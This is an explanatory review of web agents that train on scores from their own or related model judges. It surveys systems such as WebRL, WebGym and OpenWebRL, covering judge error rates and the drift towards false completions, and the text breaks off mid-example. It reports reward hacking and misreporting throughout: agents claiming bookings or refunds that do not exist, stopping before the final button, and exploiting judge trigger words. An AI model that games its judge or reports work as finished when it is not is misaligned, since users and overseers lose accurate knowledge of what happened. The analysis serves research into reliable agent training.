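# Web agents that train on their own scores: drift towards false completions and the reliability of agent purchases and bookings

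## What is a web agent that scores and trains on its own attempts?

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites. It reads pages as text or screenshots, and it clicks, types and scrolls. Companies and researchers build these agents to fill in forms, compare products, place orders and book flights or restaurant tables. Developers can improve an agent by having it attempt many tasks, using a model to judge whether each attempt worked, and training the agent on the attempts that the model passed. In some systems the judge is the agent itself or a closely related model, and neither a person nor a record from the website confirms its decisions.

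### A table for four on Friday at seven

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a table for four at a particular restaurant on Friday at seven. The agent receives this request and the first page of a reservation site, either as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree (the text outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers build for screen readers), or as both. The agent writes a line or two of reasoning and then one action, such as typing the restaurant's name into the search box. The browser carries out the action and returns a new page. In later steps, the agent sets the party size to four, picks the date, clicks 7:00 pm, enters a name and phone number, and presses the final button. A confirmation page loads, and the agent finishes by telling the user that the table is booked.

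A run, usually called a "trajectory" in papers, is one attempt at one task, including all its pages, actions and the closing message. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence that alternates between what the browser displays and what the agent thinks and does, ending with a last view of the browser. The sequence does not include the restaurant's reservation book.

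### Why a live website gives the trainer no score

A chess program can learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. A restaurant reservation, by contrast, is recorded in a database that the booking company controls. An outsider training an agent cannot query that database and sees only the pages the site sends back. A confirmation page is good evidence that the booking went through, but a person or a program has to read it and turn it into a score.

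Live sites cause other problems for training. Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, point out that the sites' content and layout keep changing, so nobody can repeat an attempt under the same conditions, and that researchers cannot make a live shop run out of stock on demand. Agents also change the sites they practise on, sometimes by paying for things. Each successful practice booking at a restaurant would reserve a table that nobody would use.

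Garg and colleagues therefore built replicas of eleven popular sites, among them OpenDining, a copy of the reservation service OpenTable. When a run ends, a program compares the replica's stored data before and after, and it passes the run only if every value the task requires matches exactly. This is an environment-state check, a test that reads the site's records to see, for example, whether an order exists in the database. Such checks take labour because somebody must build the replicas and write the conditions for each task, and *REAL* has 112 tasks. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, used a model to score its runs because checking the final state for each of its varied tasks was infeasible.

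Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, tried having Claude 3 Sonnet write the checks instead. It often made up the success condition, such as a web address that did not exist, so most tasks became impossible to learn. Human reviewers would do better, but *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes human verification as costly, slow and hard to extend across many applications.

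A judge is the model or program that decides whether a run succeeded. (Papers also call it an "evaluator", "verifier" or "outcome reward model".) WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, uses a language model as its judge because, according to *WAREX* (2025), the people running the benchmark don't control the sites. Judges differ in what they are given to read. Zhou and colleagues gave theirs the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer, and asked for a 0 or a 1. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) receives the goal, the actions with the agent's reasoning, the text of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. It has to answer questions about side effects, loops and wasted steps before the question about success, so that it considers possible problems first.

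The argument for trusting such a judge is that checking a task is easier than doing it. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model may be poor at finding a product and putting it in a cart, yet good at confirming from a screenshot that the product is there. This is persuasive for a cart, which is visible on the screen, but less so for a reservation, because the page may not match the booking record. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) notes that on live sites, judges that work from screenshots cannot check the state behind the screen.

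### The training loop

With a judge in place, training can run without people. The loop has four steps.

1. Propose tasks. A model writes instructions for the agent to practise on. For well-known sites, Zhou and colleagues found that the site's name alone was enough context.
2. Attempt them. The agent works through each task in a real or simulated browser and produces runs.
3. Score the runs. The judge passes or rejects each one.
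4. Update the weights. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to act as it did in the runs that passed.

The cycle then repeats with the updated agent. In its simplest form the fourth step is imitation of whatever passed, known as filtered behaviour cloning. Zhou and colleagues used it on LLaVa-1.6 models in 2024, and *WebGym* (2026) used an equivalent update on Qwen3-VL-8B. For a batch of runs, the update increases

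$$\sum_{\tau} \hat r(\tau) \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\tau$ is a run, $a_t$ is what the agent did at step $t$, $h_t$ is the task and everything the agent had seen by then, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action. The factor $\hat r(\tau)$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. A rejected run drops out of the sum. A run that passed contributes all its steps, whether or not it deserved to pass.

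This formula does not include the true outcome. Zhou and colleagues explain in their set-up that the real reward, whether a user's task was done satisfactorily, stays hidden during training, and a model's verdict replaces it. Jiang's survey draws the same distinction for the whole field, between the ideal reward for measuring an agent and the proxy that the loop optimises.

Self-training means changing a model's weights using its own runs, selected or weighted by a score. An early example for web agents is *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024), in which a model learned from synthetic data it generated. Systems that store lessons in a memory file without changing the weights may also learn from incorrect scores, but they are not self-training in this sense.

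### Who gives the score

Sources of the score differ in how independent they are of the agent.

The least independent grader is the agent itself. The model that attempted the booking gets a new prompt and grades the run with the same weights, so whatever led it to misread the page the first time is still there when it reads the page again.

The scorer can also be a copy or relative of the agent. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways two models can be related: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or they belong to the same family, like two sizes of GPT. A model inherits from another if it is fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. A frozen earlier version of the agent also counts as a relative. Jiang treats even a frozen version as part of the agent when it gives feedback, because shared descent preserves shared biases.

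An unrelated model from another developer is a more independent judge, but models from different developers can still be related. Zhou and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge LLaVa agents that had first learned from runs Claude 3 Sonnet produced, which counts as inheritance under Li and colleagues' definition. The variants in which Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2-VL as proposer and judge were closer to independent.

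It is unsettled how much a judge favours models related to it. Li and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the results. In four of six comparisons, the judges clearly favoured the models trained on their own output; in the two that paired GPT-4o with Llama, there was almost no effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites later work in which a preference for the judge's own family remains after adjusting for quality. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that judges share a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for text from a judge's own model. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight leaned towards their own answers and nine leaned against them. These findings all concern written answers, not web runs,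 where even an unrelated judge looks at the same screenshots as the agent.

An environment-state check is independent in a stronger sense. It does not read the agent's account or the page at all, only the records.

Self-generated reward is a training score that comes from the agent itself, a copy of it or any other model, without human labels or a check of the website's records. Jiang uses a narrower definition and classes a fixed outside judge as external feedback. The wider definition is more useful for bookings because in both cases the score is given without checking the website's records for the reservation.

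### When the verdict and the reservation disagree

The Friday booking can end in four ways, depending on whether the reservation exists and what the judge decides.

| | Judge passes the run | Judge rejects the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Reservation exists** | The confirmation page is on the screen and the judge accepts it (true positive). | The site saved the booking, but the last screenshot caught the page still loading (false negative). |
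| **No reservation** | The site held the 7:00 slot for five minutes and displayed "Table for 4, Friday, 7:00 pm". The agent never pressed the final button (false positive). | The restaurant was full at seven and the agent reported this (true negative). |

Suppose there are 100 such runs, with invented numbers. The reservation exists in 40 of them, and the judge passes 36 of those and rejects 4. The reservation does not exist in the other 60, and the judge passes 12 of those. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10%. The apparent success rate is the share of all runs that the judge passes, here 48 of 100, or 48%. The true success rate is the share of all runs that succeeded according to an environment-state check or careful human labels,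 here 40%.

The share of failed runs in the training data depends on how often the agent succeeds, and not only on the judge's false positive rate. In this example, 12 of the 48 runs that passed are failures, so a quarter of the runs the agent learns to imitate are wrong. If the same judge scores a weaker agent that succeeds in 10 of 100 runs, it passes 9 successes and 18 failures, and two thirds of the training runs are wrong. With training in mind, Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision, the share of passed runs that succeeded.

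Even the true rate depends on someone's decision about what counts as done. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that most users who asked for a table through the booking site Resy would accept one booked through OpenTable, unless they had said otherwise. If the restaurant is full, their outcome measure records a failure even though the agent did nothing wrong, but a separate process score gives credit for the work. Written checks, including checks of the environment's state, depend on the conditions someone chose and can be too strict. Lù and colleagues had experts label runs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, and only 56% of the runs that the experts called successful passed the benchmarks' own rules. *WAREX* used the language-model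 judge supplied with *REAL* because it was more accurate than the hard-coded check of stored data.

### False success, false positives and drift

A false success is a run in which the agent says the task is done but the records show it is not. A false positive is a failed run that the judge passes. If the agent announces a booking that does not exist and the judge notices, the run is a false success but not a false positive. A run can also be a false positive without being a false success, as when the agent runs out of steps on the page with the five-minute hold and says nothing, but the judge passes the run anyway. The two often occur together. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, includes a run whose record reads like a completed task. Several judges accepted it, but the human label was "fail".

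*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no such entry. Advani contrasts this with "honest failure" (here called acknowledged failure), in which the agent says it could not finish. Of 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about a fifth ended with a message that fit both descriptions or neither.

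An agent can report a false success without intending to deceive. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, and the test set-up sent back a forged "success" response. The model declared the task finished without opening the order to check its status. In a simpler case that Garg and colleagues reported in 2025, an agent asked to buy two items put one in the cart, clicked the wrong button for the other, and went through checkout as though it had both.

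Drift is a change over training in which the apparent success rate rises faster than the true one, or rises while the true one falls. It is more than a judge being wrong by a steady amount. Write $s$ for the true success rate, $p$ for the false positive rate and $n$ for the false negative rate. The apparent rate is then

$$a = s(1-n) + (1-s)\,p.$$

If $p$ and $n$ stay at 20% and 10%, the judge overstates the success rate, but a true gain of ten points appears as a gain of only seven. With any judge better than chance, drift can occur only if these error rates change.

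The judge's pass rates can change without harm. An agent that learns to wait for the confirmation page to load will have fewer good runs rejected. This raises the apparent success rate, whether it was below or above the true rate, without adding any false bookings. A rise in $p$, the share of failed runs that the judge passes, is harmful. Suppose that after some rounds of training 42 of 100 bookings exist instead of 40. The judge passes 38 of those 42, but it now also passes 29 of the 58 failures. The apparent success rate has risen from 48% to 67%, although only two more bookings exist.

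## How do existing systems turn their own scores into training?

A judge's verdict changes the agent only when a training program uses it to update the weights. Most systems do this in one of two ways. In filtered fine-tuning, the program trains the agent to imitate the runs that passed and discards the rest. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the program compares several attempts at the same task, and the agent learns from the failures as well. In some published systems, a program scored the final test, while in others the training judge or a similar model did.

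### Imitating passed runs and comparing runs in groups

Papers often describe filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning because REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning algorithm Zhou and colleagues used, becomes filtered fine-tuning when every reward is 0 or 1. Filtered fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate every step in a passed run, including the useless ones. The base model in *WebGym* often repeated an action that did nothing, so the training program dropped every step that left the screenshot unchanged, even from successful runs.

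Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) starts from a group of attempts at one task. The judge scores each attempt, and the program computes an advantage for run $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the run's reward, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes the agent's outputs more likely if they come from runs with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Because the judge scores only the whole run, every step in it gets the same advantage. A limit called clipping stops any single update from changing the probabilities too much. (A third method, preference optimisation, trains on pairs of better and worse behaviour; Agent Q used it in 2024.)

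If the agent tries the Friday booking five times and the judge passes two runs, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each passed run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about +1.22, and each rejected run gets −0.82. If the judge also passes a run that stopped on the page with the five-minute hold, the mean rises to 0.6. The false booking moves from −0.82 to +0.82, the two real bookings drop from +1.22 to +0.82, and the two remaining failures fall to −1.22. If the agent admitted in one of those failed runs that it could not finish, training now discourages that admission more strongly.

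If all five runs get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and the group provides no training signal. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of five and discarded such groups, which concentrates training on tasks that the agent completes only sometimes. With an accurate judge, a task that the agent always fails has no effect on training. But if the judge mistakenly passes one of the five failures, that run's advantage is (1 − 0.2)/0.4, or +2, the highest value possible in a group of five.

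Yang and colleagues compared the two methods from the same starting model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Under filtered fine-tuning, the training reward looked competitive at first, but success on the test tasks fell steadily to below 30%. Success rose above 50% under the group-relative method. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the filtered version also lacked the rule for discarding uniform groups. Zhou and colleagues and *WebGym* both improved their agents with filtered fine-tuning, but the method has no way to reduce a bad habit that also appears in passed runs.

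### What the 2024 systems showed

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* filtered its agent's runs without a separate judge. The agent, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, attempted all 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The filter removed runs in which the model wrote that the task was "impossible" or that it "cannot" make progress, gave an empty or "N/A" answer, or hit an error. About 43% of the 58 remaining runs had succeeded by WebArena's programmed checks, compared with 7% of all runs.

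This filter keeps runs in which the agent did not admit failure. More than half of the runs it kept had failed, and it discarded more than half of the successful ones. "N/A" is the correct answer on some WebArena tasks (an agent that always gives it scores 4.68%), so the filter also removed any runs that correctly gave that answer.

Training on the kept runs, together with tasks and web pages that the model invented, raised the score from 7.14% to 9.36%. This is the study's 31% relative gain, or 18 more tasks out of 812. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so the 2.2-point gain is encouraging but not decisive. The agent had also practised on the test tasks, though without their answers. Training on the invented material alone lowered the score to 6.16%. A second round of self-training did not help either. The score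 was 8.37%, against 8.87% after one round on the same kind of data. More runs passed the filter in the second round, but a larger share of them were failures.

Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their agents practised on tasks that a model proposed, not on the test tasks. Their LLaVa-1.6-7B agent had first learned from runs by Claude 3 Sonnet. On the 208 tasks of WebArena Easy, which are scored by programmed checks, self-training raised its success rate from 18.0% to 24.6% when Claude 3 Sonnet proposed the practice tasks and judged the attempts. The rate rose to 26.0% when Qwen2-VL-72B did both, and to 23.1% when the much weaker Qwen2-VL-7B did. As an agent, Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the test tasks, so the LLaVa agent cannot have improved by copying its skill. This supports the idea that a model can check tasks it cannot do.

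The results of training depended on what the judge was asked. When Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet approve individual steps instead of final outcomes, it approved them too readily, and the agent performed worse after training than before.

On live websites in the WebVoyager benchmark, the 7B agent improved from 14.9% to 22.3% and a 34B version from 22.2% to 33.0%, but Claude 3 Sonnet scored both the training and these tests. Human annotators who reviewed 200 runs for each method disagreed with Claude on 8.6% of them. The runs Claude wrongly passed and wrongly failed nearly cancelled out, so its success rates differed from the annotators' by only 1.7 points on average. Training on Claude's scores reduced the 7B agent's visual hallucinations, in which it often gave confident answers that the page did not support, from 37% to 23%.

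*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge instead of prompting an existing model. The judge, an 8B model, reads the instruction, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page. A program then compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to "YES" and "NO". Qi and colleagues trained it on runs from the training tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller, human-verified version of WebArena, and from variants of those tasks with different place and product names. The benchmark's own reward function labelled these runs. The judge was right about 80% of the time, both on the benchmark's test tasks and on 100 runs labelled by people. GPT-4-Turbo, given the same inputs, was right about 72% of the time.

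After each phase, *WebRL* uses a model to write variations on the tasks that the agent could not do. A critic, a second trained model, estimates the agent's chance of success from the starting page. The program keeps tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75, and people remove those that are clearly impossible. In one example of what the agent learned, it searched for a pharmacy "within a 20-minute walking distance", found nothing, and tried a shorter query instead of repeating the same one.

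The update also limits how far the agent moves from its previous version. It minimises

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - A\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the agent from the previous phase, $s$ is what the agent sees, $a$ is its action and $A$ is the estimated advantage of that action. A larger $\beta$ allows smaller changes. Here the advantage comes from the critic and not from a group of attempts. Qi and colleagues describe the problem they are addressing as "policy distribution drift". They mean that an agent can forget old skills while it learns new tasks, which is different from a widening gap between apparent and true success. Without the limit on change and without a store of earlier successes, plain fine-tuning left the agent worse than it began.

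Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.8% to 42.4% on 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, as measured by the benchmark's programmed checks. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations had already raised it to 20.6%. From there, filtered fine-tuning on its own runs would have raised it only to 23.0%, while the full *WebRL* method added 21.8 points, far more than chance would explain on 165 tasks. Llama-3.1-70B similarly went from 23.0% after demonstrations to 49.1%. Training with a judge that is wrong one time in five can therefore still produce a large real improvement. However, this judge was trained on programmed checks, and people had screened the tasks, so the result does not show that an agent can improve this much without any outside labels.

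### A loop that stopped improving

The system in *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to pure self-scoring. It had Llama-3.3-70B attempt 1,516 tasks and judge its own attempts, then fine-tuned the model on those it had judged successful. An earlier system with a similar design had used GPT-4o as the judge. Fang and colleagues removed GPT-4o from the training loop but kept it as the judge for the final test.

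On 473 WebVoyager tasks, the first round raised the success rate from 33.0% to 38.7%. The second and third rounds gave 38.2% and 38.7%. On Mind2Web-Live, the model scored below the untrained model after all three rounds, but only by one or two of the 53 tasks.

Fang and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, saying that the agent specialises in familiar routes through a site and stops finding new ones. The second round of the 2024 WebArena study suggests another possible cause, because its training data contained more failed runs. The two explanations are compatible. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that gains depend heavily on how developers model the reward, order the tasks and keep the test environment stable, because feedback on the web is sparse.

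To get past the plateau, Fang and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama-3.3-70B as a world model, which predicts the text of the next web page from the current page and the agent's action. They used it in place of live websites to generate new runs, each up to seven steps long, for tasks that the agent had failed on the real sites. Llama-3.3-70B judged these runs too. Adding the accepted ones to the first round's data raised WebVoyager success to 42.5% and Mind2Web-Live success to 22.6%.

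The predicted pages were often wrong. GPT-4o scored their overall coherence at about 52 out of 100 on average, and at about 45 from the third predicted page onwards. Fang and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the agent needs to learn to choose actions flexibly, not to learn exact page contents. That is plausible for learning where a "sort by" menu usually is, but less reassuring for bookings, since a world model can produce a confirmation page when there is no booking system.

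At test time, the agent can also use the world model to preview the outcomes of several actions before choosing one. With two steps of preview, its success rate on WebVoyager rose to 51.4%. GPT-4o both chose among the previewed actions and judged the finished runs, so this is the system's least independent result.

### How 2025 and 2026 systems train

Some newer systems avoid model judges. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 for task success, which a comparison table in *OpenWebRL* (Yang and colleagues) lists as rule-based. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) had models rebuild real sites so that programs could check the results. These methods need an environment that the trainers control. The three systems in the table that trained on the open web, including *OpenWebRL* itself,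 all used a model to judge success.

*WebGym*, from January 2026, uses GPT-4o to judge each run against a checklist. GPT-4o first breaks the task into facts that must hold, such as the right product and the right price. After the run, it picks the screenshots that contain evidence and judges each fact separately. The run earns a reward only if every fact passes. If a source benchmark provides a reference answer, that answer overrides the judge. On 80 runs labelled by people, the checklist made GPT-4o's passes more reliable, but it also rejected more good runs. *WebGym* accepts this trade-off because a missed success only slows learning, whereas errors can accumulate over long tasks.

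With this reward, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from websites it had not seen in training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain. But the same GPT-4o procedure scored both training and test, so behaviour that wrongly passes the checklist would raise both the training reward and the test score.

*Weblica* (2026) uses a GPT-4o judge to filter runs by Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, leaving 51,700 for fine-tuning, and then to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The judge's verdicts matched human judgements 88% of the time.

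*OpenWebRL*, from June 2026, also combines the two methods. Yang and colleagues first had a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, attempt thousands of tasks, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the results. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter agent on only 412 of the successful runs. This made it skilled enough to succeed sometimes, which group-relative training requires. They then ran 90 rounds of reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, producing about 54,000 attempts.

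In this second stage, the program consults the judge, GPT-4.1, only if the agent has declared the task finished and given a final answer. A run that reaches the step limit scores 0, and one that ends in repeated formatting errors scores −1. The judge receives the task, the answer, the action history and three recent screenshots, with instructions to trust the screenshots if they conflict with the history. A typical training run uses 43,200 of these verdicts, which cost about $545 in total.

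The average success rate across three live-website benchmarks rose from 39.3% for the original model to 52.0% after fine-tuning and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. To avoid the cost of GPT-4.1, Yang and colleagues trained an 8B model to reproduce its verdicts. On 500 runs held back for comparison, the 8B model agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. That rate measures how well it reproduces GPT-4.1's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. An agent trained with the 8B model as its judge averaged 68.3%.

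Yang and colleagues also tried a third judge, an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B from the agent's own model family. The training reward went higher than with the other judges, but success on the test was well below what the agent achieved with them. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to earn the score without doing the task. They could detect it because a different model, GPT-4.1, scored the test. For the agent trained under GPT-4.1, the same model judged both the training and the test, so a similar but smaller problem could have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o and o4-mini scored the main benchmark results, which makes those results a little more independent, but both models are from the same developer as GPT-4.1.

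These are small open models. Yang and colleagues note that the strongest web agents remain largely proprietary, with closed training data and methods. The published methods may therefore differ from those that leading companies use to train their agents.

### Which judges confirmed the gains

The table lists each system's training judge next to its test judge. If an agent first learned from demonstrations or a stronger model, its starting figure was measured after that step, so the gain reflects training on scored runs.

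| System and agent | Judge in training | Judge in the final test | Same kind? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat (2024) | Filter for admitted failures and errors | Programmed checks | No | 7.1% to 9.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, LLaVa-1.6-7B (2024), WebArena Easy | Claude 3 Sonnet | Programmed checks | No | 18.0% to 24.6% |
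| Zhou and colleagues, LLaVa-1.6-7B (2024), WebVoyager | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet, with a human check of samples | Yes | 14.9% to 22.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Trained 8B judge | Programmed checks | No, but the judge learned from such checks | 20.6% to 42.4% |
| Fang and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B (2025), WebVoyager | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Both are models, from different developers | 33.0% to 42.5% |
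| *WebGym*, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (2026) | GPT-4o with a checklist | GPT-4o with a checklist | Yes | 26.2% to 42.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking (2026) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o and o4-mini | Yes, from the same developer | 52.0% to 68.4% |

The best evidence that training on a model's scores can produce real improvement comes from Qi and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues on WebArena Easy. Both tested the agent with programs that played no part in judging its training runs. If the agent had learned only how to get high scores from the training judge, its scores on these tests would not have risen. However, not all of the programs check the state of the environment. Some WebArena checks compare the final web address with the expected one, which is a weaker test than finding an order in a database.

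The 2025 and 2026 gains in the table depend on the verdicts of model judges. They could still be real, because a rise from 52% to 68% under two different test judges would be hard to get from one judge's quirks alone. *OpenWebRL* also finished tasks in fewer steps, down from 14.0 to 8.9 on average. But a judge similar to the one used in training can't show how much of the gain is real. If GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini all accept a page that looks finished, training on the verdicts of one raises the scores from the others.

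The test tasks also leave purchases and bookings largely untested. Zhou and colleagues barred their agents from personal accounts during live browsing. In DeepShop, the shopping benchmark in the *OpenWebRL* results, the agent searches for, compares and selects products, and a judge scores its final answer, so it can pass by naming the right product without placing an order.

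## Why can training on one's own scores favour confident but wrong completions?

Qi and colleagues' agent gained more than 20 points under a judge that was wrong about one time in five, so an agent can improve even when its judge makes many mistakes. Which failed runs the judge passes matters more than how many mistakes it makes. If it passes every kind of failure equally often, its mistakes mostly slow training down. But training can teach the agent to claim success if the judge passes failed runs more often when the agent claims success than when it admits failure.

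### Fixed error rates slow learning without misdirecting it

The formula for the apparent success rate $a$ can be rearranged to show how it depends on the true rate $s$. With $p$ for the false positive rate and $n$ for the false negative rate, as before, it becomes

$$a = p + (1 - p - n)\,s.$$

The apparent rate equals FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × the true rate. For a judge with a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 10%, this is $a = 0.2 + 0.7s$, so scores range from 20% for an agent that always fails to 90% for one that always succeeds. As long as the two error rates stay the same for all runs and add up to less than 1, the score can rise only if the agent succeeds more often.

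Statisticians call the factor $1-p-n$ Youden's index, or $J$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out its effect on group-relative training. Let $u$ be the share of the agent's attempts at a task that fail, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. On average, $u$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2.$$

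If $J$ is positive, failures become rarer, and the judge's errors affect only how quickly this happens. If $J$ is zero, the agent does not improve, and if it is negative, the agent gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards, and the model improved when $J$ was positive and got worse when it was negative. Under the equation, nothing changes either when $u = 1$, which means that the agent always fails the task.

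Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and sometimes inverted the rewards for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one point of the noise-free result, although the 95% interval allowed a loss of up to 2.9 points. With 30% inverted, the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, so the training signal weakens but on average keeps the right direction until half the groups are inverted. Plesner and colleagues note that these random inversions do not represent a judge's persistent blind spots.

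*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty judges and checkers and found that random errors mostly delay learning. They also lower the final result if the training budget is fixed or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiments with $J = 0.3$, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives, and 20.8 with no errors.

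### When the error rate depends on what the agent does

A judge of web runs does not pass failures at random. Its verdict depends on what the run looks like, including the last page and the agent's closing message. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the judge passes a particular failed run $\tau$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p(\tau)$ over all the failed runs that the agent produces. The expected score is then

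$$a = (1-n)\,s + (1-s)\,\bar p.$$

The average $\bar p$ depends on the agent as well as the judge. A judge with frozen weights and an unchanged prompt can have a rising false positive rate because the agent has started to fail in different ways. If $n$ stays fixed, a small change in the agent changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta a \approx (1-n-\bar p)\,\Delta s + (1-s)\,\Delta \bar p.$$

The agent can therefore raise its score by succeeding more often, which increases $s$, or by failing in ways that the judge passes, which increases $\bar p$. The training program receives only the verdict, so it cannot distinguish a real success from a failure that the judge passed.

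Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time, with $n$ at 10% and $\bar p$ at 20%. If $\bar p$ rises by ten percentage points, the score rises by six. To gain the same six points by completing more tasks, the agent would need to raise its true success rate by almost nine points. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the same rise in $\bar p$ adds 9.5 points to the score. The incentive to produce failures that look finished is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent rarely completes.

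Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of long decimal numbers. Because they knew every correct answer, they could build specific faults into the checker and track the true and apparent scores separately. Random errors delayed learning. A checker that wrongly rejected every answer in English also delayed it, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

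False positives that the models could learn to trigger had worse effects. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Its false positive rate reached almost 100% by about the fiftieth training step, so nearly every answer earned the reward and the models had little left to learn from. When Egashira and colleagues accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer, the checker started with fewer false positives but the outcome was worse, so its initial error rate did not predict the effect of training.

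Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular trigger word. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct working, and their true performance levelled off below the normal result. With "python", they began to write Python-like code and invent its output, and true performance fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger. The models could add "Certainly" to good work, but with "python" they wrote code and invented output instead of doing that work.

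A web agent could learn both kinds of habit. It can add a confident closing message just as easily whether or not it has made the booking. Stopping at the review page with the right date and time on the screen is more like the "python" case, because the agent does it instead of pressing the final button. Applying the arithmetic example to websites is an inference.

An earlier study of agents in games, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found similar problems. It examined rewards based on how closely a model's representation of the agent's behaviour matched its representation of an instruction. These rewards could favour partial completion, such as picking up a tool without fixing the machine. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to perform the easiest actions that earned a reward. In tests with simulated errors, false positives lowered the final score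 more than false negatives did.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* also argues that, for agents that operate desktop software, false positives reinforce wrong behaviour, while false negatives mainly slow learning. But it assumes the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are fixed for each operating system, so its model of the judge doesn't cover an agent whose failures become more convincing during training.

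### A worked example with two tasks

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a judge passes 85% of true successes, 45% of false successes and 5% of acknowledged failures. The agent trains by filtered fine-tuning, and after each round it reproduces exactly the mix of runs that passed. If $x_k$ is the share of runs of type $k$ and $q_k$ is the judge's pass rate for that type, the next share is

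$$x_k' = \frac{x_k q_k}{\sum_j x_j q_j}.$$

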